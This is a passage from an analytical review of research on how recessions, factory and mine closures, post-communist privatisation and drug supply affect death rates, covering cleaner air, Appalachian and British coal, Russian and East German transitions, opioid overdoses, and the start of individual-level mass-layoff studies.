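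Cleaner air is the best-supported explanation for why recessions lower death rates. Factories, power stations and traffic emit fine particles, which pass through the lungs into the blood and damage the heart. For each percentage-point rise in unemployment, a county's concentration of these particles fell by about 0.18 micrograms per cubic metre, or 1.7 percent of the national average before the recession. Pollution and deaths both fell immediately and stayed lower, which fits this explanation. The pattern across groups also fits, since less educated people tend to breathe dirtier air.

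How many of the avoided deaths cleaner air explains is much less certain. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated its share in three ways:

| Method | Share of the fall in deaths in 2007–09 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the drop in particles by an earlier estimate of how a day's exposure affects older people's deaths | 17–35% | Treats a year of exposure as 365 times as harmful as one day |
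| Compare counties with similar downturns but different drops in pollution | About 20% | Errors in measuring pollution would make its share look too small |
| Use only the pollution change caused by downturns in upwind counties | Possibly all | An upwind downturn could also affect a county through trade or commuting |

A share of at least a fifth is reasonable. The claim that cleaner air explains everything rests on the last method alone.

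The mechanism affects how economists judge the deaths avoided. If people live longer because their neighbours drive and produce less, they gain a benefit they did not choose or pay for. Finkelstein and colleagues calculate that, if a year of life is worth five years' consumption, counting longer life as a benefit more than halves what a 45-year-old would pay to avoid future recessions.

### Factory jobs and other jobs

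Deaths rose after NAFTA and the China shock, and cleaner air makes this more puzzling. Factories pollute, so losing them should clean the air at least as much as losing shops or building firms.

Finkelstein and colleagues compared these shocks by estimating how much mortality changed for each one-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio. In the quarter of zones most exposed to NAFTA, employment fell by 1.24 points and mortality rose by 1.93 percent relative to the least exposed quarter. Dividing the two gives roughly 1.6 percent more deaths per point of employment lost. The formal estimate, which accounts for the gradual path of job losses, is 1.44 percent. They made the same calculation for the China shock and the Great Recession, and also measured how deaths moved with ordinary yearly changes in local employment.

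The Great Recession figure here is a fall of 0.75 percent, which differs from the earlier 0.5 percent partly because one is measured per point of employment and the other per point of unemployment. Unemployment also changes when people start or stop looking for work.

The shocks also differed in the kind of jobs they destroyed. About 15 percent of the jobs lost in the Great Recession were in manufacturing, close to manufacturing's 12 percent share of employment at the time. Manufacturing accounted for 82 percent of the jobs lost after NAFTA and 91 percent of those lost after the China shock.

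That pattern alone is weak evidence, because trade shocks and recessions differ in many other ways. So the researchers compared zones within the Great Recession, when some lost mainly factory jobs and others mainly jobs in construction, shops and services. They estimated the effect of each type of loss while holding the other constant. A one-point fall in manufacturing employment raised the death rate by 1.4 percent on average over 2007–16, while a one-point fall in other employment lowered it by 1.1 percent.

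If m is the manufacturing share of the jobs lost, the predicted percentage change in deaths for each one-point fall in total employment is

1.4 × m − 1.1 × (1 − m)

For the Great Recession, m is 0.15 and the formula gives a fall of about 0.7 percent, close to the figure for the recession as a whole. On these estimates, a downturn lowers deaths if less than about 44 percent of the lost jobs are in manufacturing and raises them if the share is higher.

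Finkelstein and colleagues then used the recession's two effects to predict what other job losses should have done. They first re-estimated both effects using yearly employment, so their predictions differ somewhat from those of the simple formula.

| Source of job losses | Manufacturing share | Estimated change in deaths per point of employment lost | Change predicted from the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
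| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% | |
| Ordinary yearly changes, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% | −0.30% |
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.44% | +1.14% |
| China shock | 91% | +1.54% | +1.40% |

The match is impressive because the estimates for NAFTA and the China shock use no information from the recession. The sector result remains in the paper's revised abstract. But the margins of error are wide. The NAFTA prediction is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 2.5 percent, so a statistical test could not easily have distinguished a fairly poor prediction from a good one.

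The method also assumes that each shock affected deaths only through employment. The Great Recession lowered house prices as well as employment, for example, and the calculation attributes any effect of lower house prices on deaths to the lost jobs. The estimates per point of employment are useful for comparing shocks, but they don't isolate the effect of losing a job.

Unlike the NAFTA analysis, the split within the recession does not compare places with similar manufacturing shares. Zones that lost many factory jobs in 2007–09 were often in states such as Michigan, Indiana and Ohio, where deaths may have been rising for other reasons. The manufacturing effect was only 0.4 percent in 2007–09 and grew to 1.8 percent in 2010–16, when illicit fentanyl, a powerful opioid, was spreading through the eastern half of the country. Harm that built up slowly from lost factory jobs would produce the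 same timing, and deaths after NAFTA also rose gradually, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Older recessions also fit the formula poorly. Manufacturing employed a larger share of Americans in the 1970s and early 1980s and lost many jobs in the downturns of those years, so the formula would predict small falls in deaths, or even increases. But Ruhm found his strongest falls in that period. Finkelstein and colleagues could not test the formula on those recessions because their data begin in 1986. The earlier recessions may have done less harm than permanent closures because employers often recalled laid-off factory workers when orders returned.

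### Who lost the jobs, and what the jobs paid

Nobody has established why losing factory jobs raises deaths when losing other jobs lowers them. Finkelstein and colleagues discuss two possible explanations and leave the question open.

One possible explanation is that deaths rise whenever men aged 25 to 44 lose work, whatever the industry, and manufacturing employs many of them. The trade evidence fits this idea. Each point of import competition from China raised death rates by about 4 percent among men aged 25 to 64 but had no clear effect on men over 65. After the Great Recession, by contrast, death rates fell by similar percentages at all adult ages.

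To test this, the researchers split the recession's job losses by industry and by type of worker. The table shows how a one-point fall in each kind of employment changed the whole population's death rate.

| Who lost the jobs | Manufacturing jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–44 | +1.5% | −1.9% |
| Everyone else | +0.9% | −0.8% |

Deaths fell most when young men lost jobs outside manufacturing, and rose when women and older men lost factory jobs. If the workers' age and sex explained the result, young men's job losses should have raised deaths both in and outside manufacturing. The estimate for young men in manufacturing is only just distinguishable from zero, and the researchers had to infer each group's job losses from survey data. But the other three estimates are clearer, and together they are strong evidence against this explanation.

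The test covers only age and sex. Factory workers may also have differed from other workers in their education, their health, or how many relatives relied on their pay. Education alone is unlikely to explain why factory decline raised death rates, because the people whose death rates fell in the Great Recession were the less educated.

The other explanation is that factory workers had more to lose. Economists call the gap between what a job pays and what the worker could earn in the next best job a rent. Suppose a machinist earns $30 an hour and could otherwise get $18 in a warehouse, while a shop assistant earns $15 and could get $14 elsewhere. If both lose their jobs and take these alternatives, the machinist's pay falls by 40 percent and the shop assistant's by about 7 percent. Manufacturing jobs tend to pay more, last longer and be unionized more often than other jobs, so their rents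 are probably larger.

This explanation is more plausible but also untested. Finkelstein and colleagues did not measure rents or check whether deaths rose more in zones where the lost factory jobs paid better relative to the alternatives. That comparison would also show whether the harm is specific to factories, since some jobs outside manufacturing also pay well above the alternatives.

Rents also explain only why losing factory jobs is more harmful than losing other jobs. They do not explain why losing other jobs lowers deaths. Explaining that still requires cleaner air or some other effect of a weaker economy. Rents also do not directly explain the extra deaths after NAFTA among people past working age.

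## Mine closures and the collapse of industrial regions

Miners had even more to lose than factory workers. Coal companies paid high wages to men with little schooling, often in places without another large employer. If deaths rise after factory closures because workers lose large rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere), deaths should also rise after mine closures. But closures also end miners' exposure to dust that damages their lungs, which could prevent some deaths.

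### The Appalachian boom and bust

Coal prices jumped in the 1970s after new regulations and an oil embargo. By 1983 oil had become cheaper, western states had opened rival mines, and better machinery had reduced the need for miners. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2004), in *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust*, studied 32 counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia that got at least 10 percent of their earnings from coal in 1969. They compared these counties with 139 others of similar population in the same states that had no coal in the ground. The table shows how much faster or slower the coal counties grew each year than the comparison counties.

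| | Boom, 1970–77 | Bust, 1983–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +2.0% | −2.7% |
| Total earnings | +5.0% | −5.5% |
| Employment outside mining | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Earnings outside mining | +1.2% | −2.0% |

From 1978 to 1982, when prices were stable, the two groups grew at about the same rate. That makes it more likely that coal caused the differences in the other years.

For each mining job lost in the bust, the county also lost about 0.35 jobs in construction, shops and services, twice as many as it had gained for each mining job added in the boom. Those figures come from year-to-year changes. When Black and colleagues measured changes over five years, they found a loss of 1.1 local jobs per mining job. The five-year figure probably better reflects a closure's effect on a town, because shops can stay open for a while after their customers lose their pay.

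Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) used the same boom and bust to study disability benefits in *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*. Their estimates imply that a 10 percent fall in a county's earnings raised payments from Disability Insurance, the federal programme for workers too ill to work, by 3 to 4 percent. By the same estimates, it raised payments from Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are disabled or old, by 4 to 7 percent.

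Disability payments also fell when earnings rose in a coal boom, although a boom does not cure disabling conditions. Some people with health problems evidently work when pay is good and claim benefits when it isn't. A rise in disability claims after a closure is therefore weak evidence that people's health has worsened.

### What happened to the miners

American coal employment fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021, mainly because hydraulic fracturing made natural gas cheap. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) uses tax and census records to follow about 29,500 people who worked full-time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011. It compares them with 123,000 other full-time workers, adjusting for age, sex, race, earlier pay and size of employer. The coal workers earned about $92,000 in 2011 and the others about $77,000, even though only 7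 percent of the coal workers had a college degree, compared with 38 percent of the others.

Between 2012 and 2019 the coal workers lost the equivalent of 1.6 years of their earlier pay. They worked about a third of a year less than similar workers and earned 17 percent less in the years they worked. In years when they worked outside mining, they earned about 30 percent less. These averages include coal workers who kept their jobs, so the typical laid-off miner probably lost more.

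Coal workers who changed industry earned 30 percent less per year of work if they stayed in their commuting zone and 34 percent less if they left it. Colmer and colleagues conclude that these workers were hurt more by having skills that other employers did not value than by a lack of jobs nearby. People who move differ from people who stay, so this comparison cannot show what would have happened if more miners had left.

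Disability benefits replaced very little of the lost pay. Members of the coal group born in 1960 or later spent an extra 0.2 years on Social Security benefits, which at their age are almost always for disability. Across the whole coal group, household Social Security income rose by 0.08 of a year's pay, about 5 percent of what the workers had lost.

British miners seem to have fared worse. Coal employed almost 240,000 people in 1981 and about 60,000 in 1991. Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2024) found in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* that displaced miners earned 80 to 90 percent less one year after losing their jobs and still earned much less fifteen years later. They estimated the total loss at four to six years of earlier pay. That is not directly comparable to the American figure, because they counted only miners who lost their jobs and followed them for longer. The damage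 to local employment also lasted. World Coal's *Closing coal mines has long-lasting negative effect* puts the share of adults on out-of-work benefits at 15.7 percent in Fife and Falkirk, two former mining areas in Scotland, and 10.9 percent across the country.

These studies of earnings cannot show whether closures killed anyone. Colmer and colleagues even left workers who died out of their sample.

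### Losing the job and leaving the dust

Coal dust scars the lungs, causing a disease called pneumoconiosis. It killed 4.3 and 4.6 percent of the miners in two long American follow-up studies and 1.6 percent in a British one, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis on international studies of prevalence*. Dust also contributes to other lung diseases.

Miners nonetheless often look healthier than other men. *Mortality of an extended follow-up of British coal workers* (2008) covers almost 18,000 miners followed for up to 47 years. At first they died of lung cancer and other lung diseases less often than other men in their regions, but later they died of them more often. Mines hired fit men, and the dust took decades to cause disease, although the researchers could not fully separate the effects of dust and smoking. American miners still die of heart disease less often than other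 men, possibly because hard physical work keeps them fit, as UIC School of Public Health's *Modern coal miners suffering higher fatality rates from lung diseases* suggests. Comparing laid-off miners with the general population could therefore show few extra deaths even if losing work had harmed them.

Czech miners provide rare evidence on leaving dusty work without a mine closure, because the country moved men out of underground jobs once they reached a legal limit on dust exposure. *Mortality in Miners with Coal-Workers' Pneumoconiosis in the Czech Republic* reports that 6,687 of these men who had no pneumoconiosis died at a rate 14 percent below that of Czech men generally, while 3,476 miners with the disease died at a rate 10 percent above it. Leaving in time probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because it also separates healthy men from sick ones.

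The clearest district-level evidence comes from *The health legacy of coal mining* (2024), which matches mining districts in England and Wales with socially and economically similar districts that had no mines. In 1981 the mining districts had 123 more deaths a year per 100,000 men and 67 more per 100,000 women. By 2019 the gap had shrunk to about 11 deaths for men and 20 for women. It narrowed fastest in the 1990s, as the industry disappeared.

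This fits the idea that closures removed a danger, but the study was not designed to measure the harm of losing the jobs. It paired equally deprived districts, which removes from the comparison most of the deaths that unemployment and poverty would cause. The result for women is hard to explain by dust, because very few women worked underground. Smoking or coal smoke in the home may explain part of the gap for both sexes. Because dust disease develops slowly, some of the improvement in the 1990s may have come from cleaner mines in earlier decades.

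Deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide stayed high in former mining areas. *Why deaths of despair are higher in former coal mining communities* (Saville, 2026) compares deaths from 2015 to 2023 in places in England and Wales with and without a mining past. Alcohol-related deaths were 27 to 52 percent higher in the former coalfields, and suicides were 7 to 19 percent higher. Drug poisoning deaths were also more common, though drug supply may explain that gap as much as job loss does. The gaps appeared even where the last mine had closed more than 50 years earlier.

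After Saville adjusted for deprivation, the gaps narrowed, but alcohol and drug deaths remained higher, as did suicides in places where mines had closed more recently. Saville concludes that poverty alone cannot explain the pattern. That seems right, but the closures may not explain the rest. Saville did not compare death rates before and after the closures, and people in mining towns may already have drunk more than people elsewhere when the pits were open. Adjusting for deprivation could also hide some of the harm, since the closures helped make these places poor.

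Both British findings can be true because deaths of despair are a small share of all deaths. Overall mortality in the coalfields could move close to that of similar places even as more people there died from drinking.

Children are a better test than miners of the harm done by closures, because they had no dusty underground jobs to leave. Brey and Rueda, in *The Death of King Coal and the Scars of Deindustrialization*, followed Britons born in 1958 and 1970. Those who lived through pit closures as children had worse health throughout their lives and less wealth as adults, and the health effect extended to their own children. Moving away only partly protected those who left.

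### Russia's single-industry towns

Russia had an estimated 4 million extra deaths between 1990 and 1995, mostly among working-age men. Many Soviet towns had depended on one enterprise that provided housing, health care and child care as well as jobs. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017) examined whether death rates were higher in towns where the state sold that enterprise quickly.

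They chose ten towns where the main enterprise had privatized at least 90 percent of its shares within two years. They matched these with ten towns where it had privatized less than half in any two years, using eight characteristics from the start of the transition, such as mortality, wages and medical provision. In 2014 and 2015 interviewers visited homes in all 20 towns and asked residents whether and when their parents, siblings and husbands had died, what work these relatives did and how much they drank.

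The main analysis covered 12,086 men, of whom 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998. The death rate was 17 percent higher in the fast-privatised towns after adjusting for age, education and occupation. After also adjusting for drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty, it was 13 percent higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 26 percent. The estimate for women was similar, at 18 percent, but it was based on only 406 deaths and could be due to chance.

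Two checks support the finding. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before any sales. They also did not differ later among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s, so the families in the fast-privatised towns were probably no less healthy to begin with.

The town study was part of an older dispute. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee compared post-communist countries and linked mass privatisation to a 12.8 percent rise in death rates among working-age men. Critics replied that countries differ in many other ways, and that a pattern across countries may not hold for individuals. All three also worked on the town study, which addresses much of this criticism by comparing individuals in similar towns within one country.

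The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that the fall in alcohol prices between 1990 and 1994 was the main cause of the rise in Russian deaths. Even if he is right, vodka would explain the 13 percent gap in the town study only if it was cheaper, or did more harm, in the fast-privatised towns. Azarova and colleagues had no town-level prices to check.

A more serious problem with citing the study as evidence about unemployment is that about 13 percent of the men were out of work in the 1990s in both the fast- and slow-privatised towns. Men without work did die at higher rates, but because they were about as common in both groups, job loss as measured did not cause the gap in mortality, though the relatives may have forgotten shorter spells without work. Unpaid or lower wages, lost clinics and housing, or fear of losing a job are more likely causes, but the study does not measure them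 well enough to choose between them.

The recorded drinking habits are also inconclusive. Adjusting for them, along with smoking, marriage and poverty, reduced the gap only from 17 to 13 percent. But relatives were recalling how much someone drank about 20 years earlier, and poor measurement would make drinking seem less important than it was.

### East Germany after unification

East Germany's economy also collapsed quickly. The Treuhand, the agency that took over state-owned firms in 1990, sold or closed most of them by the end of 1994. The share of working-age people with jobs fell from 83 percent in 1990 to 65 percent in 1999, according to *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London 2026), a blog post that draws on earlier research. Meanwhile, West Germany sent the East about €80 billion a year, half of it for pensions, unemployment benefits and other social support.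 Median disposable income in the East settled at about 85 percent of the western level.

The fertility rate fell immediately, dropping 40 percent between 1990 and 1991, according to research by James Witte and Gert Wagner that London cites. It did not return to roughly its earlier level until about 2010.

Job losses cannot explain all of such a sudden fall in East German births. Most babies born in 1991 were conceived between spring 1990 and spring 1991, before many of the layoffs. Fear of unemployment may have been enough to make couples wait. But the end of the East German state also changed child care, housing, education and the freedom to travel, all of which could have led young people to delay having children. The later recovery in births is consistent with such a delay but does not prove it.

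Life expectancy in the East, however, moved closer to the West's. In 1989 it was 2.4 years lower than in the West for men and 2.6 years lower for women, according to *The German East-West Mortality Difference*. By 2013 the gap was 1.2 years for men and 0.1 for women. Grigoriev and Pechholdová (2017) report in *Health Convergence Between East and West Germany* that women in the East had since moved slightly ahead of women in the West.

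London credits the transfers with preventing a mortality crisis. They may well have helped, but death rates fell mostly among people who had not lost jobs. *Levelling up* attributes the rapid gains of the 1990s largely to pensioners, whose incomes rose steeply when the western pension system took over. This is good evidence that older people live longer when their circumstances improve, but much weaker evidence on whether benefits protect a laid-off worker of 45.

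Working-age men in the East did less well. *Does the Mortality of Individuals with Severe Disabilities Contribute to the Persistent* attributes about 29 percent of their extra mortality relative to western men in 2000 to accidents, suicide and other external causes, with an especially high share at ages 15 to 29. This is a reason to doubt that the transfers protected everyone, though it does not show that unemployment caused these deaths.

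Even for pensioners, income was only one of several things that changed. Hospitals received modern equipment, drugs became easier to get, and shops sold a better range of food. *Closing the life expectancy gap* treats benefit spending and the number of heart-imaging machines as possible causes, both of which rose after unification. Closing old factories probably also cleaned the air, and cleaner air seems to have saved lives in the Great Recession. Smoking habits from decades earlier also affected the East-West gap in life expectancy. Migration probably hid some of the improvement, because people who move for work tend to be healthy, so those who stayed in the East would have been sicker on average.

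### Speed, one employer and income support

The Russian result suggests that a slower transition saves lives, but death rates fell in East Germany, where the transition was just as fast. One plausible reason for the difference is that East Germans got western pensions, benefits and hospitals almost immediately, whereas Russian town governments rarely had the money to take over when enterprises stopped paying for housing and clinics. Speed may be dangerous mainly when services disappear faster than anyone replaces them. This is a guess based on two countries that also differed in wealth, drinking and much else.

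A slower decline did not protect American miners. Their industry shrank over a decade, but few could use that time to find comparable work, and the gap between their cumulative earnings and those of similar workers was still widening in 2021. Germany's planned exit from coal power has so far cost workers less. Triantafyllou (2026) estimates in *Earnings lost in the green transition* that it reduced annual earnings by 8.6 percent, with the losses mostly among power-station workers rather than miners.

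When a region depends on one employer, job losses there also harm people who never worked for it. Appalachia lost shop and construction jobs, and Kraynak (2025), in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, found that falling demand for coal also reduced home values, school spending and the number of people moving in. Miners' pensions would not restore school spending, so income support for displaced workers and money for local services address different losses. East Germany received both, which is another reason its experience cannot show what either would do alone.

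East Germans' life satisfaction dropped sharply after 1990. Although household incomes had risen, satisfaction at its later peak in 1999 was still slightly below its level just before unification. London takes this, along with the fall in births, as a sign that money cannot replace the status and purpose that work provides. The lower satisfaction could equally reflect disappointed hopes, since East Germans had begun to compare themselves with the West.

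## Overdose deaths: lost jobs or drug supply

The best-known explanation of American overdose deaths also centers on lost status and purpose. Anne Case and Angus Deaton argue that deaths of despair (overdoses, suicides and alcohol deaths) rose because working-class life declined over decades, as good jobs for people without degrees disappeared. Christopher Ruhm argues instead that overdoses rose mainly because opioids became easier to get and then more potent.

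Overdose deaths in the United States rose by about 520 percent between 1999 and 2023, according to the CDC's *About Overdose Prevention*. According to *Geographical Aspects of Recent Trends in Drug-Related Deaths*, Ruhm found that counties where doctors prescribed more opioids had more drug deaths, even after correcting for death certificates that don't name the drug.

Comparing unemployment with overdoses cannot show whether lost jobs or drug supply caused the deaths, because addiction also causes people to lose their jobs. *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France* reviews the American research and describes the results as mixed, especially on the direction of causation. Better evidence comes from events that changed local jobs or drug supply for reasons unrelated to local addiction.

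### Car-plant closures

Car makers rarely close a plant because of drug use in the surrounding county. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) followed 112 counties until 2016. All were near American assembly plants operating in 1999 and had a very high share of manufacturing jobs. Of these, 29 were in commuting zones where a plant closed between 2002 and 2009. In 2001 both these counties and the other 83 had about 1 opioid death per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65, and death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the closures.

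The rates then diverged for five years, by the end of which the closure counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 than expected from the comparison counties, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 14.6. Venkataramani and colleagues call this an 85 percent increase, although 8.6 is about 72 percent of the 12 deaths per 100,000 they report in the comparison counties. White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase, at 20.1 per 100,000, followed by older white men at 12.8. The effect was much smaller in counties with less manufacturing, which is consistent with the closures causing the increase.

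Only ten commuting zones had a closure, so a few unusual places could strongly affect the result. The method accounts for changes in drug supply that affected the whole country in the same year, but not for a wave of heroin that reached the closure counties first. Venkataramani and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such local changes.

In the comparison counties, the opioid death rate rose from about 1 to 12 per 100,000 although no car plant closed there. These counties may have lost other factory jobs, but a rise that steep suggests the closures worsened an epidemic that was already growing for other reasons.

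### Robots and coal country

O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, found that industrial robots raised the overall death rate among people aged 45 to 54 between 1993 and 2007. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers led to eight more deaths per 100,000 men of that age and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Deaths from overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease all rose, though not in every age group or for both sexes.

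The increase in suicides supports the despair explanation more than the trade evidence does. After Congress made normal trade relations with China permanent, overdoses rose in exposed counties but suicides hardly changed.

Robots still account for a minority of overdose deaths. Penn LDI reports a 12 percent increase in overdose deaths among working-age adults over the study period. According to *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, an earlier version of the research attributed nearly one in five overdose deaths among men in manufacturing counties to automation, and one in ten among women.

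The evidence from coal country is weaker. Meit, Heffernan and Tanenbaum (2019), in *Investigating the impact of the diseases of despair in Appalachia*, found that in 2017 the death rate from overdose, suicide and alcoholic liver disease at ages 15 to 64 was 45 percent higher in Appalachia than in the rest of the country, a gap that had widened over two decades. But Appalachia includes many places that never depended on coal, and its miners lost work in states that did little to limit opioid prescribing when a powerful new painkiller arrived.

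### Where OxyContin was hard to sell

That painkiller was OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma launched in 1996 and marketed heavily to family doctors for ordinary long-term pain. At the time, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's market researchers recommended promoting OxyContin only in states without the forms.

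Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, learned this from court documents and used it to compare states. OxyContin distribution was more than twice as high in the states without the forms. Before 1996, those states had fewer overdose deaths than the other five, and deaths in the two groups followed similar trends, but within a few years the states without the forms had more.

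| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 in states without the forms | Estimated rate if they had used the forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | about 6.6 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | about 10.3 |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that states without triplicate prescription forms would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had used them when OxyContin was launched. The effect kept growing after all five states that had used the forms dropped them. In 2010 Purdue made the pills harder to abuse, and many users switched to heroin, which dealers later mixed with fentanyl. States that had seen less OxyContin also had fewer deaths from these drugs.

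Two checks support this. Michigan and Indiana stopped using triplicate forms in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths rose as fast as in states that had never used the forms. This suggests the forms protected people mainly by discouraging Purdue's marketing. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms mostly did not cover, sold equally well in states with and without the forms.

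Alpert and colleagues found no similar pattern in other deaths of despair. If the states without the forms had been in steeper economic decline, suicides and alcohol deaths should have risen there too. This supports the finding about OxyContin, but it doesn't show that job loss is harmless, because the study compares states by drug marketing, not job losses.

The estimates in the last column of the table also imply that OxyContin supply explains only part of the rise in deaths. Even with the forms, the death rate would have more than doubled between 1996–2000 and 2011–2017. Other drugs, economic decline or both could account for the rest.

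### Job loss where drugs are plentiful

Both explanations can be right. Drug supply could determine how many people can get a dangerous drug, while job loss makes some of them more likely to start using it, use more or relapse.

Dean and Kimmel tested this in counties that lost jobs to trade. Each loss of 1,000 jobs was associated with a 2.7 percent increase in opioid deaths, Dean reports in Good Authority, a political-science publication. Where fentanyl had entered the heroin supply, the increase was about 11 percent. The regions that fentanyl reached years earlier also differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits what happened after the car-plant closures, when younger white adults died mostly from illicit opioids and older white men mostly from prescription ones.

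If a closure raised overdose deaths by 70 percent wherever it happened, it would add 1.4 deaths a year per 100,000 people in a town that had 2, and 21 in a town that had 30. Dean and Kimmel's result suggests the real difference may be larger, because the percentage increase was higher where the drugs were deadlier.

### Losing factories without an overdose epidemic

Germany, France and Britain also lost many factory jobs, but none has had overdose deaths on the American scale, so job loss alone is not enough to cause an overdose epidemic.

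In countries where opioids are scarce, job loss may kill people in ways other than overdose, such as through drinking in the former British coalfields. Counting only overdoses could understate the danger of job loss in these countries.

Most other rich countries also have more generous benefits and health insurance than the United States. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (2026) notes that American regions with weaker safety nets have higher mortality. Comparing countries therefore cannot show whether scarce opioids or better benefits protected European workers.

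Canada has public health insurance for all residents, yet fentanyl has killed many people there. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in British Columbia in which each percentage-point increase in the fentanyl content of street drugs was associated with 0.072 more drug deaths per 100,000 people. The relationship varied widely between districts and was negative in some. Still, Canada's experience suggests that health insurance alone does not protect people once a drug this potent is common.

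### Overdose deaths since 2023

American overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023 and fell 40.5 percent to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026, according to Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*. The annual rate is now about 19.5 deaths per 100,000 people, down from 32.3 in 2022. CDC (2026) gives a similar figure of 67,798 for the year to March. These counts are provisional.

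The despair explanation does not easily account for such a rapid fall in overdose deaths. The closed factories did not reopen, and the decline of working-class life that Case and Deaton describe took decades. Job loss may still affect where people die of overdoses and who is most at risk, but something else must explain why the national total dropped so quickly.

The drug supply is the obvious candidate to explain the fall in overdose deaths. Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade explains much of the fall. They used American and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions among drug users. The University of Maryland, where some of them work, attributes the disruption to a change in the availability of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

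Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by region, reasoning that if purity drives deaths, deaths should also have risen when purity rose. The table shows how monthly fentanyl death rates changed.

| Region | Purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Purity fell by more than half (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
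| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that falling purity alone cannot explain the decline in deaths. They suggest that addiction treatment and other public health work, changes in behaviour, recovery from the pandemic and fewer new users may also have contributed.

Their test relies on purity figures from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which for a time in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures. These tend to be purer, so part of the apparent doubling may reflect a change in what the agency tested. This weakens both the original case for a supply shock and the evidence against it.

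Deaths involving cocaine and stimulants such as methamphetamine also fell, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). A fentanyl shortage could explain some of this decline, because many people who die of overdoses have taken several drugs, but it would not explain any decline among people who had taken no fentanyl.

Dasgupta and colleagues also compared overdose deaths with consumer sentiment, a survey measure of how people feel about the economy. Deaths were lower when sentiment was higher, as the despair explanation would predict, and the correlation was stronger than the one Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity. But the relationship reversed after Dasgupta and colleagues adjusted for the trends in both series. Both series changed after the pandemic, which can easily make them look connected.

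Overdose deaths have fallen nationally but risen in some areas. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that they fell in 842 counties and rose in 430 in the year to March 2026. Several of the counties with increases were in Arizona and New Mexico. One possible reason is that Arizona's users switched from counterfeit pills to powdered fentanyl later than users elsewhere. Jennings notes that health officials there are still studying the increase.

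### What to expect from a future job shock

The evidence suggests that another large loss of good jobs would raise overdose deaths, but by an amount that depends heavily on which drugs are available. For example, a shock that raised national overdose deaths by 10 percent would have added about 11,000 deaths a year at the 2023 peak and would add about 6,700 at the 2026 level.

Drug supply can change within a year or two for reasons unrelated to employment. Purdue's marketing, the 2010 change to its pills and the spread of fentanyl all affected deaths. *Importing the Opioid Crisis?* estimates that fentanyl smuggled in with legal imports accounts for 14,000 to 20,000 deaths a year, and finds that neither import competition nor geographic differences in deaths of despair explain the pattern. A forecast that applied the car-plant estimate to a new round of layoffs would assume that the drug supply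 of the 2000s and early 2010s was still in place.

Places where many people already use opioids would be at the greatest risk. Suicides and alcohol deaths depend less on the illicit drug market, so they may be a better guide to distress from job loss. However, studies of trade and automation differ on whether suicides rise.

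## People followed after mass layoffs, including office workers

A county's death rate doesn't show whether the people who died after a plant closed had worked there. To find out, researchers use government records on individuals to compare people whose firm closed or shrank with similar people whose firm did not. American employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Social Security Administration keeps a national file of deaths. In the Nordic countries, a personal identity number links records of each resident's employer, hospital stays and cause of death.

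### How the comparisons work

In the best-known study, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same firm from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30 percent below its peak. This gave them 7,256 displaced men and 14,317 others. They tracked deaths until 2006 with a model of the form

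ln(p_it / (1 − p_it)) = δD_it + βx_i + effects of age and year

Here p_it is the probability that man i, if still alive, dies in year t. D_it is 1 if he has already been displaced and 0 if he hasn't, and x_i describes his earnings in 1974–79. Displacement multiplies the odds of dying by e^δ. Two to three years after displacement, δ was 0.69, so the odds had roughly doubled.

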